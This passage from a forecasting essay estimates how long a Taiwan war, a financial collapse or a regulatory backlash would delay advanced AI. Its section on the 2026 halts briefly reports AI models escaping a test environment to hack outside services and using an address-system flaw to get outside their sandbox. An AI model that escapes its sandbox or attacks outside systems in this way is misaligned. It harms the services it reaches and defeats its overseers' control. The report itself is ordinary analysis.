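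Building new plants takes the longest. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020, and advanced production there began around the start of 2025. TSMC did this in peacetime, with its own engineers and Taiwanese suppliers. A wartime government might get a plant built faster, but every builder would be competing for the same ASML machines. Sanders adds that companies might hesitate to invest without knowing whether the conflict would spread or end, since either would change the value of a new plant.

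*Taiwan war timelines* quotes two very different estimates of the recovery, without the reasoning behind either. One is that rival firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other is that world microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

Samsung or Intel might match TSMC's technique in twenty months, but they could not replace its volume that quickly, given how long the Arizona plant took. Fifteen years seems too long if only Taiwan is lost, because nearly half of the world's chips are made elsewhere, in plants well beyond the technology of the early 2000s. For output to fall that far, the war would have to reach the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or the United States, or cut their trade with one another. If the damage stays in Taiwan, about five years is a better central estimate.

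### From lost chips to lost years

Lost chips delay AI only to the extent that progress depends on a growing supply of them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this for METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

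In the model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Improving the algorithms takes experiments, which also need computing power, and may get harder as the easy ideas run out. Over time, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental computing power. If computing power for both training and experiments grows half as fast, the time horizon therefore grows half as fast too.

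The evidence for this is reasonable but thin. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so that training compute varied while the algorithms stayed the same. The time horizon rose with compute along roughly the same line in both families, levelling off somewhat at the top. They do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

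In OpenAI's own spending projections, the growth of computing power slows after about 2028, even without a war. Under those projections, the model forecasts that AI able to complete a one-month task half the time will arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

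The same reasoning gives a rough way to convert a war into a delay in AI. OpenAI's computing power for research and training had been doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year, which is nearly the same rate as the time horizon. If the world's stock of AI chips had been growing at that pace, the chips installed in the last year before the war would make up about 70% of the stock. The table covers the case where production then falls to a tenth of that year's level, no chips wear out and growth later returns to its old pace. In the last column, half of the former progress also continues without any new chips.

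| Production stays at a tenth for | Stock of chips grows by | Delay if progress follows computing power | Delay if half of progress needs no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 12% | 1.6 years | 0.8 years |
| 5 years | 35% | 4.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 15 years | 104% | 14.4 years | 7.2 years |

If AI progress follows computing power exactly, a war would delay AI by nearly as long as it delays the chip industry. Shifting chips from customers to research would recover some of that time, because each doubling of research computing equals seven months of progress on the old trend. A government that pooled the chips of four equally large companies could give a single project two doublings, or fourteen months.

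### Whether algorithms could make up for the chips

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms, which is a reason to prefer the last column. If that is right, researchers might continue to improve their models on a fixed stock of chips. But algorithms can account for most of the gains and still depend on chips. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits Whitfill and colleagues' view that algorithms improve through experiments.

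The disagreement is therefore about whether more research labour can replace more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues leave labour out of their main model, and they acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. In an appendix they add labour as a second input, which lets progress continue while the chip supply is flat, as long as research labour keeps growing.

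Lifland and colleagues attributed much of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI itself, which suggests that AI labour already matters. In a war, AI systems working as researchers would let companies continue their work without hiring anyone. These AI researchers would compete with experiments for a limited stock of chips, although more efficient algorithms would let each chip support more AI researchers. The assumption that half of progress would continue is a guess between none and all of it continuing.

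Governments could also shorten the delay. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that US or Chinese leaders might recognize the importance of advanced AI during the conflict and start secret projects like the Manhattan Project. State money would replace some of the private investment lost in a wartime depression, and state guarantees would address Sanders's worry that companies would hesitate to build plants. But money could not produce advanced chips in the first year or two, because the plants to make them would not exist.

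The same rivalry could make the delay longer. The post also predicts attacks on chip plants and data centres if both governments treat AI as decisive, and argues that enough sabotage on both sides could delay AI significantly. Data centres would be obvious targets because they hold the existing chips everyone would be relying on.

### What would make the delay last decades

Lost production alone would rarely delay AI by decades, even in the pessimistic column of the table. The delay becomes that long if chip supplies grow slowly for many years and AI turns out to need far more computing power than already exists.

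If transformative AI needs a hundred times as much computing power as companies had when the war began, they would reach that level in about four years at the old growth rate of 3.3-fold a year. At 20% a year they would take 25 years, so the war would delay AI by over two decades. If AI needed only three times as much, reaching that level at 20% a year would take six years instead of one. A war that came when AI was nearly finished would therefore delay it much less than the same war a decade earlier.

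Losing Taiwan would not be enough to slow growth to 20% a year. The world would also have to lose an essential supplier elsewhere, such as ASML, whose machines nobody else can make. *Taiwan war timelines* describes one way this could happen: China disables American chip plants, the United States retaliates against Chinese ones, and perhaps nobody is left making chips. Algorithmic progress would also have to slow down without new hardware, and no capable government could spend enough on rebuilding to restore rapid growth. These conditions could occur together, since a wider war would damage suppliers, research and public finances at once. But they would have to last for decades after the fighting stopped, even though anyone who rebuilt chip production would have an enormous market to themselves.

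If the chips are lost for a year or more, a sensible range for the delay is one to ten years, with a middle estimate of three. The low end fits a long blockade that leaves the plants standing. The middle estimate lies between the two estimates for a five-year interruption, with some allowance for chips moved into research. The high end fits a wider war that halts most advanced production, with algorithms making up part of the loss. The probability of a delay of twenty years or more is small, perhaps 5%.

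The loss of Taiwan's chips alone has well under a 1% chance of becoming a permanent setback. Escalation to a wider war is the larger danger. More than 40% of the experts in Aylward and colleagues' survey expect a world war within ten years, and 43% of that group think the most likely trigger is Taiwan or the seas around it. If such a war turned nuclear, its effects would belong in the forecaster's separate estimate for nuclear war.

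## A financial depression: how likely it is and how long it would set AI back

A financial collapse would leave the chip plants standing but take away their customers' money, unlike a war over Taiwan, which would leave AI companies with too few chips to buy. The length of the delay would depend on how soon investors came back and how much more computing power AI needed when they left.

### Share falls, recessions and depressions

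When AI shares fall, companies raise less money by selling stock, and lenders charge more interest. Alphabet could keep building data centres with its advertising income, but a start-up that pays for its computing with investors' money might have to cut back within months.

A recession is a fall in the economy's total output, usually by a few percent and for no more than a year or two. In a recession, customers would put off buying AI services, and spending on AI would slow or dip. A depression is deeper and lasts longer, and it often comes with a banking crisis, so companies lose sales, investors and loans at the same time. A depression is the only one of these events that would probably halt the AI build-out for years by itself.

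A fall in AI shares could do the same without a depression if investors stopped believing that AI would ever repay its costs. They would have no reason to return when the economy picked up. The estimates below therefore define the setback by AI spending. A funding collapse means that world spending on AI chips and data centres falls by at least half and stays down for two years or more.

### How AI companies pay for computing in late 2026

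Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is as much as $740 billion, compared with roughly $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. If the four companies halved their spending, they would lose the growth since 2025 but still buy a great many chips, because they would be spending only slightly less than they did that year, when AI improved quickly.

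By October, the spending had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web, meaning that more money was going out than their businesses brought in. Lenders cover the difference. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year. That is more than double last year's figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

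Bonds are only part of what the hyperscalers owe. The Bank of England puts their total exposure at just over $4 trillion, including existing debt, leases, guarantees and promised purchases (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). None of this is a loss yet, but a company that has signed a long lease on a data centre must pay even if its AI revenue is lower than expected.

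The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. A fall in AI revenue would then hurt both companies, and the Bank thinks such links make trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. It also found that little trouble had yet spread and that British banks remained resilient.

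The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. The end of the AI boom could cause a recession that would cut spending further, because AI now supports much of the economy. The Stimson Center's *Top 10 Global Risks* attributes 40% of US economic growth and 80% of stock market growth to AI.

### How often depressions happen

Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, searched long-run national records for falls of at least 10% in output or consumption per person. They found 152 falls in output across 36 countries and 95 in consumption across 24. Dividing the number of falls by the number of normal years gives a country about a 3.6% chance of entering one each year, or about 2% for falls of 15% or more. The average fall lasted three and a half years from peak to trough.

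These rates are too high for a forecast that counts war separately. Barro and Ursúa matched a fall in consumption with a fall in output in 112 cases, and 31 of those were in countries fighting a war. Leaving those out lowers the 3.6% rate to about 2.6%. The United States, where most of the AI money is, has done better than the average country. Barro, in *What Are the Odds of a Depression?*, counts only two US depressions since 1870, a fall of 16% in 1917–21 and one of 25% in 1929–33. Two in 157 years is 1.3% a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume one in 200 years, or 0.5% a year. A rate of 1% a year, with a range of 0.5% to 2.5%, fits this evidence.

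A stock market crash should raise the estimate. Barro and Ursúa (2017), in *Stock-market crashes and depressions*, found in records from 30 countries that a crash came with a 31% chance of a minor depression and a 10% chance of a major one. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in The American Prospect, defines a crash as a loss of at least 25% after inflation and puts the chance of a depression without a war at 20%. Spread over four years, 20% is a little over 5% a year.

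Chip shares have now fallen about that far, but the whole US market has not, so a forecaster can stay at 1% and move towards 5% if the market does. Even then, a depression would be less likely than not. Barro gave the United States a one-in-five chance of a depression during the last financial crisis, and income per person fell by only about 5%.

### How long economies take to recover

Reinhart and Rogoff (2014), in *Recovery from Financial Crises*, tracked income per person through 100 systemic banking crises, 63 of them in advanced economies. Income took an average of 8.4 years to return to its earlier peak, and the median was 6.5 years. In 43 of the crises, income began to recover but fell again before reaching that peak. The United States took ten years to recover after 1929 and six after 2007.

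At least eight of the hundred recoveries took twenty years or more. India's after 1929 was the longest, at 31 years, and Peru's after 1983 took 25. Banks were not the only cause in some of these cases. Spain's 26 years included its civil war, and the Dutch crisis began in 1939. Reinhart and Reinhart (2010), in *After the Fall*, found that growth was usually lower in the decade after fifteen severe post-war crises, but that a completely lost decade was not typical.

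These recovery times could be too short or too long as estimates of how long a depression would delay AI. When income returns to its old peak, it is still below where it would have been without the crisis, so the full loss lasts longer than 6.5 years. But AI investment could recover long before average income does, if investors think AI is one of the few things worth funding.

The type of crisis matters too. Hardy and Sever, as summarised by ITIF (2020), found that in the four years after a banking crisis, patenting fell by 9.3 percent more in industries that rely heavily on outside finance than in industries that do not. They found no such gap after other kinds of economic crisis. AI companies used to be more like the self-financing industries, but each year of heavy borrowing makes them more dependent on outside finance.

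### Invention in the 1930s

According to the Patent Office, US patent applications fell by about 37% between 1929 and 1933, a little less than the drop of over 40% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report. Economic historians disagree about whether the Great Depression held back technical progress, though even a 37% drop looks like strong evidence that it did.

Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, found that total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it) grew by 2.31% a year in private business outside farming between 1929 and 1941. That was faster than in the 1920s (2.02%) or between 1941 and 1948 (1.29%). Field compares 1929 with 1941 because both were years of fairly full employment. An earlier comparison found slower growth, but it stopped at 1937, when about 14% of the workforce was still unemployed.

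Companies also hired researchers throughout the slump. Manufacturers employed 6,274 research staff in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940, according to *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026). Field credits the productivity surge to this research, factories finishing their move to electric power, and public construction of roads, airports and dams.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, think Field's figure is too high because it counts the effect of a better-educated workforce as technical progress. They estimate that technical progress was 1.86% a year in 1929–41, below the 1.98% of 1948–60 and the 2.21% of 1960–73. Even this lower figure is fast for a period that included the worst depression in US history.

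Most of the missing patents would have come from people working alone. *Crisis Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2020) compared counties where banks had failed with other counties in the same state. Patenting by independent inventors fell by 13% more in the counties with failed banks, and the gap lasted for seventy years. Patenting by firms did not fall, and some of the inventors went to work for firms. Later inventors cited the patents from these counties as often as before, so the crisis removed few important patents. A Hoover Institution study found that inventors around Cleveland who had been active in the 1920s kept patenting at the same rates as earlier inventors.

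Field finds that private businesses added almost no labour or capital between 1929 and 1941, so their growth came from better methods. That is a reassuring precedent if better algorithms can drive AI progress on a fixed stock of chips. It offers little guidance if AI needs ever more chips, because a chemist in 1933 could invent a new material without billions of dollars of equipment.

### The telecoms bust

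The collapse of the telecoms industry after 2000 is closer to what an AI crash might look like. In the late 1990s, companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they had promised. Lenders withdrew, and many of the builders went bankrupt, including Global Crossing in January 2002 and WorldCom that July. The US economy had only a mild recession, yet the technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index did not regain its 2000 peak until 2015.

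The cable stayed in the ground. Global Crossing listed assets of about $22 billion when it went bankrupt, and a Singaporean company later bought a majority stake for $250 million. New owners could rent out capacity cheaply because they had not paid to build it. Online video and cloud computing grew using networks whose original investors had lost most of their money.

An AI crash would leave buildings, grid connections and cooling systems that could serve for decades, like the fibre. The chips inside would be useful for less time, because they wear out and, after several years, newer ones do the same work with much less electricity. If investors stayed away for ten years, a buyer could still use the buildings but would need new chips.

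### The AI winters

Funding for AI has already collapsed twice, in periods known as AI winters. The encyclopaedia article *AI winter* dates them to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993.

The first came after researchers failed to produce the thinking machines they had predicted. When none had appeared by the early 1970s, the US defence research agency ARPA, later DARPA, began cutting its support, according to Technology's Stories. DARPA and other defence bodies supplied most of the federal money for AI, according to the National Academies, so cuts by one agency could hurt the whole field. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review in 1973, and the government stopped supporting AI at most universities.

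Funding returned because countries were competing. After Japan announced a large programme to build "fifth generation" computers, Britain responded in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey programme and the United States with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years.

*There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the 1970s were not an AI winter, because the number of people working on AI grew steadily through the decade. The field could have grown even as its funding fell, since researchers can keep a field going on little money, especially when their work needs few machines.

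The second winter began in 1987, when the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run AI programs, collapsed because cheaper general-purpose computers had caught up with them. Enthusiasm was lowest in the early 1990s. Large-scale investment didn't return until about 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips began to beat every other method of recognising images. Counted from the crash to the return of heavy investment, the winter lasted about 25 years.

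Both AI winters ended for reasons other than economic recovery. Governments ended the first for strategic reasons, and the second ended when the technology worked. Today's AI already has paying customers, so investors would have less reason to abandon it for as long as they did after 1987.

A new winter could be worse in one respect, though. Chips kept improving through both earlier winters because other buyers paid for them. The graphics chips that revived neural networks, for example, were designed for video games. AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced chips, and if they stopped buying, chipmakers would have much less money to develop the next generation.

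### What would be left after a crash

A bankrupt AI company's creditors would sell its chips and data centres, and the new owners would want to use them. Anyone who still had cash could rent or buy computing power at a fraction of its original price. For a year or two, some researchers might have more computing power than before the crash. Installed chips would keep working, as they would in a war over Taiwan, but after a crash new ones would still be on sale.

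Published methods and open models would survive too, so a university group or a small company could continue from a recent model without paying for the training that produced it. Many researchers would leave AI to earn a living if AI companies stopped hiring. But Field found that chemists and engineers generally kept their jobs in the 1930s, while construction workers lost theirs.

Governments could replace part of the money. A tenth of what the four largest spenders planned for 2026 is about $74 billion a year, which is less than a tenth of US military spending. The US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a matter of national power, and neither would want to stop while the other continued. Such a rivalry can restart funding, as it did in 1983. But state money would be harder to find in a depression. The Bank of England notes that government debts are rising around the world, leaving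 less room to respond to new shocks.

### From lost money to lost years

The Taiwan calculation needs one change for a funding collapse, because companies would still buy new chips, and those chips would improve each year. Suppose the stock of AI computing power had been growing 3.3-fold a year, yearly spending then halves, and a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. If spending returns to its old growth path after 6.5 years, the median recovery time in Reinhart and Rogoff's study, AI arrives about five years late. If half of AI progress needs no new chips, the delay is about two and a half years. A ten-year collapse would delay AI by almost eight years, or about four if half of progress needs no new chips.

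The next table assumes that spending never recovers and that progress follows computing power exactly. It shows how the delay grows with the computing power AI still needs when the crash comes.

| Computing power still needed, compared with the stock at the crash | Time at the old pace | Time with spending halved for good | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 year | 4 years | 3 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 8 years | 6 years |
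| 100 times | 4 years | 17 years | 13 years |
| 1,000 times | 6 years | 26 years | 20 years |

The table probably overstates the delays. Spending could not have kept tripling every year for long, so some of the slowdown would have come even without a depression.

The case for a short delay is that transformative AI probably wouldn't need a thousand times more computing power, and that somebody would start spending again well before 26 years had passed. Companies with profitable businesses could buy failed rivals' equipment. If AI services were still earning money, lenders would return once the weakest borrowers had failed.

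A depression would delay AI by decades only if AI needed far more computing power than exists, its revenue disappointed investors so badly that they stayed away as they did after 1987, and no government stepped in on a large scale. Chips would also have to stop improving quickly, which is the most important condition. If a dollar bought only 10% more computing power each year, reaching 100 times the existing stock on halved spending would take at least 35 years. A long AI slump could itself slow chip improvement by taking away the chipmakers' best customers.

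### Estimates for a funding collapse

A depression in the United States would probably cause AI funding to collapse, so the 1% yearly rate of depressions adds about 0.8% a year to the rate of setbacks. AI could also lose its funding without a depression, as telecoms companies did. The two AI winters in the seventy years since the field began suggest a rate of about 3% a year for this kind of collapse. The range runs from 1%, because of doubts about the first winter, to 6%, because of how much AI companies now owe. Together these give a setback rate of about 4% a year, with a range of roughly 1% to 8%. Any collapse caused by a war over Taiwan should be counted as part of the risk from the war.

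A reasonable range for the delay is six months to eight years, with a middle estimate of two. The middle estimate is a little below the two and a half years calculated for a collapse of median length, because researchers could use cheap second-hand chips. The high end corresponds to ten years of halved spending with little help from better algorithms. The probability of a delay of twenty years or more is perhaps 5%, about the same as for Taiwan, although the most likely cause here is a loss of interest in AI rather than a loss of factories.

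The chance that a funding collapse permanently stops AI is below 0.5%. For that to happen, investors and governments everywhere would have to ignore AI until the cut-off in 2200, even as old methods became cheaper to retry.

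## A public or regulatory backlash: how likely it is and how long it would set AI back

A backlash could stop AI companies even if they had plenty of chips and money, because governments, courts or neighbours would block their next step. It might begin with an accident, mass lay-offs or higher electricity bills. It would end when people changed their minds, which can take anywhere from weeks to half a century, so its length is harder to estimate than the time needed to rebuild a chip plant.

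### What each kind of restriction slows

Some restrictions slow the research and training that produce better models, while others slow only customers' access to existing models. For example, keeping AI out of one country's hospitals and courtrooms would hardly change when somebody builds AI able to do nearly all work.

If companies need a licence to train a model, development waits for the regulator, but if they need one only to release it, they can train its successor in the meantime. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so a longer one could have slowed research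 as well as restricting use.

A ban on large training runs directly slows AI development, and the size of the slowdown depends on how much researchers can do with less computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a rough rule on a Lawfare podcast in August that a tenfold cut in computing power would make AI research about three times slower. The table applies that rule to a five-year restriction, after which computing power immediately returns to its normal level.

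| Computing power left to researchers | Speed of research | Delay after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 72% of normal | 1.4 years |
| A tenth | 33% of normal | 3.3 years |
| A hundredth | 11% of normal | 4.4 years |

Kokotajlo offered the rule as a guess. If it is roughly right, a cap has to be very tight to delay AI by nearly as many years as the cap lasts. The delay could still be longer than the cap if companies stopped building data centres while it was in force and had to start again afterwards.

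A town or state that refuses a data centre delays AI only if the company can't build it elsewhere. In July 2026 New York became the first US state to impose a moratorium, which blocks new large data centres for up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion. That is about 1.4% of the about $740 billion that the four largest spenders planned for this year, and the projects can move to another state. Refusals would matter more if they spread to most places with enough spare electricity.

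Lawsuits mostly cost money. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' copyright claims and went on training models. A court can cause more delay when it finds that a regulator has skipped a required step. In 1971 opponents of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland won such a case, and US officials stopped issuing reactor licences for about eighteen months while they rewrote their environmental procedures.

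Withdrawing public money sets a technology back when nobody else will fund it. Congress refused further funds for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and Boeing dropped it. Cuts in government support also helped bring on the first AI winter in the 1970s. Today private investors pay for nearly all frontier AI, so similar cuts would hurt university researchers far more than the leading companies.

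Restrictions on use can still slow development, because a company that cannot sell its best model has less to spend on the next one. Anthropic warned that the government's standard, if it applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Restrictions can also delay the adoption of AI that is already capable. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, names regulation as almost the only reason AI might take more than ten years to go from being able to do most knowledge work to doing half of it, though he adds that regulators have held up even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years. Forecasts that define transformative AI as AI that *does* nearly all work should include such delays, but forecasts of when it *can* do that work should not.

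### Public opinion and the law in late 2026

Americans were wary of AI before this year's incidents. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, while a tenth were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Neither survey measured how many people would change their vote over AI, which is what would lead a legislature to act.

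Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down that summer, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for a slowdown. About a thousand employees of AI companies had already signed a petition asking for governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this internationally.

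President Trump is the main obstacle to a federal law. In September, just after agreeing with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI's dangers, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot. His term runs until January 2029. Yet his administration, without asking Congress, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so his opposition to a general slowdown does not rule out sudden action against one company.

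The laws already in force require paperwork and precautions, but no major government forbids companies to train a more capable model. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computing power to train, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to meet them. California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents since January. In a call for federal legislation, OpenAI wrote that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

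This leaves plenty of room for a backlash to grow. It also means the industry is asking for rules while it can still influence them, which makes licensing with modest delays more likely than an outright ban.

### The halts of 2026

Three interruptions this year give the first direct evidence of how long it takes to stop frontier AI and start it again.

| What stopped | Who decided | Dates | Length | Effect |
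|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | June 12 to July 1 | 19 days | use |
| Some of OpenAI's training | OpenAI | after a hacking incident in July | two weeks | development |
| OpenAI's most capable training | OpenAI | September 20 to October 1 | 11 days | development |

The US government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove (2026) called the settlement a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

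OpenAI's July pause came after its own models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller training runs had resumed but the largest planned runs were still on hold, so the interruption at the frontier lasted longer than the two weeks. The September pause came after experimental models used a flaw in the internet's address system to reach outside services. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that it lasted 11 days. OpenAI also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model on September 28 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems (full statement in Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). That decision delayed a release but did not interrupt research.

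These halts caused very little delay. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, or 7% of a year. Even if a company stopped all work for 25 days every year, a milestone ten years off would arrive only about nine months late, and OpenAI stopped only some of its work. Its main rival, Anthropic, did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In November, after all three halts, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates.

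OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, so a forecaster can treat short halts as routine delays already reflected in the trend. The estimates below therefore count a backlash as a setback only if law or public pressure at least halves the pace of frontier development in the United States or China for a year or more, which nothing in 2026 came close to doing.

### Technologies that fear or law interrupted

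AI has no example of an interruption that long, apart from its own funding winters, so the evidence has to come from other technologies.

| Technology | Interrupted | Resumed | Length | What ended the interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments, worldwide | July 1974 | February 1975 | 7 months | scientists agreed on safety rules |
| EU approvals of genetically modified (GM) products | October 1998 | May 2004 | 5½ years | labelling laws and a trade complaint |
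| Gene therapy in the United States | September 1999 | December 2017 | 18 years | safer methods and successful trials |
| New reactors in the United States | March 1979 | February 2012 | 33 years | subsidies and concern about the climate |
| Supersonic airliners over US land | April 1973 | not yet | 53 years so far | repeal ordered in 2025 |
| New GM food crops in EU fields | 1998 | not yet | 28 years so far | |
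| Nuclear power in Italy | November 1987 | not yet | 39 years so far | |

The shortest interruption was the one researchers controlled. Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists feared that such experiments might create dangerous microbes, so they asked colleagues everywhere to stop some of the work. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California, where those who wanted to resume the work helped set the conditions for doing so. They agreed on laboratory precautions and let most experiments go ahead.

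Local politicians could still intervene. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard. This halt also lasted seven months, until February 1977, when the council allowed the experiments after a panel of residents had studied the matter.

Gene therapy treats disease by giving patients working copies of a gene. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. Regulators stopped the university's gene therapy trials, and investors lost interest in the field. The US first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in December 2017, after researchers had found safer viruses to carry the genes. The death caused at most part of that eighteen-year wait, because no treatment was ready for approval in 1999 and researchers spent some of the time on inventions the field needed anyway.

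It is also unclear how much public backlash slowed reactor construction in the United States. A partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979 frightened the public, but power companies had already lost interest in building more reactors. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, because costs were climbing and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Congress offered generous subsidies in 2005, and in 2012 regulators approved two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The first began commercial operation in 2023. The two reactors cost more than $30 billion and did not bring construction back to its 1960s scale, which shows that a technology can return in a much reduced form.

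In Europe, the length of the delay depends on whether resuming means approving GM products or growing new GM food crops. EU governments approved no new GM product between October 1998 and May 2004, when they approved a variety of maize for food. By then, new labelling rules had made approval easier to defend, and the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization. The only GM crop that EU farmers grow is a maize that regulators cleared in 1998, and many member states forbid it. In 2010 the EU also cleared a potato that the chemical company BASF had modified to make industrial starch, but farmers planted little of it and BASF withdrew it in 2012. No new GM food crop has reached EU fields since 1998, so the table has one row for approvals and another for food crops in fields.

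US regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise of sonic booms. President Trump ordered them to repeal the rule in June 2025, but no airline flies a supersonic aircraft. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and the country had shut its last plants by 1990. A second referendum in 2011 stopped an attempt to bring nuclear power back.

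### Why a list of comebacks understates the length

A forecaster who looks only at technologies that returned would get a median setback of about 12 years. The four in the table lasted seven months, 5½ years, 18 years and 33 years.

The other three have not ended yet. They have lasted at least 28, 39 and 53 years so far, and including them raises the median of all seven to at least 28 years, more than twice as long. Statisticians call such unfinished cases censored. Leaving them out removes long interruptions but keeps all the short ones, which have had time to finish.

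The error is larger for recent events. By 1990, four of the seven interruptions had begun, but only the one in recombinant DNA had ended. A list made that year of only completed interruptions would have put the typical length at seven months, while American reactor construction was in the middle of a 33-year gap.

Another bias runs in the opposite direction, because people remember long interruptions and forget short ones. Few histories of biotechnology give much space to Cambridge's seven-month pause, and this year's pauses at OpenAI may be forgotten just as fast. The seven cases in the table are famous, so they are a poor sample of everything that fear or law has stopped. The median of 28 years is best read as the typical length of an interruption serious enough to become famous.

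It is also the length of an interruption in one place, and a forecast of AI's arrival needs the delay to the whole world.

### Rivals shorten a backlash and agreements lengthen it

In nearly every case, work continued in another country. France got less than a quarter of its electricity from reactors in 1979 and about three-quarters by 1990, while American companies were cancelling theirs. China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, fourteen years before the US first approved one for an inherited disease. Farmers in the Americas planted GM crops on a vast scale while Europe hesitated. The delay was therefore short or nonexistent if measured by when the technology existed somewhere in the world.

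Recombinant DNA is the exception, because the pause was observed in every country where biologists had the necessary skill. They were a small group, most of them knew one another, and they had nothing to sell.

Kokotajlo puts the American lead over China at about six months, so a US government that wanted to keep the lead could slow down by only a few months. Trump cites the lead as a reason not to slow down at all. Gan's model suggests that if the United States stopped, a rival six months behind would catch up in about a year.

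Once a rival catches up, the length of the delay depends on its chips. Suppose America imposed a five-year ban and China drew level after one year. If Chinese companies then advanced at the old American pace, the ban would delay the world's first transformative AI by a year. But China would no longer have anyone to copy. If it had a tenth of the computing power that American companies had used, Kokotajlo's rule implies that it would advance at a third of their pace. It would make 1.3 years of progress in the remaining four years, and transformative AI would arrive 3.7 years late.

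A government can also try to hold back a rival's AI. One option Kokotajlo's group considers is for the United States to slow down a little and hold China back by force, with strict export controls, cyber sabotage or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. This could delay AI for longer than an American slowdown alone, but it could also start the kind of war that the Taiwan estimate already covers.

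An international agreement removes the competitor who would otherwise end the interruption. Such an agreement can grow out of a national backlash, and Kokotajlo now thinks the backlash is more likely to come before the agreement than after it. He argues that a deal with China would be easier once the United States had working rules at home, partly because American voters want regulation whatever China does. People who distrust China often insist instead that the United States must not regulate until China does.

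### *AI 2040: Plan A*, a delay with an end date

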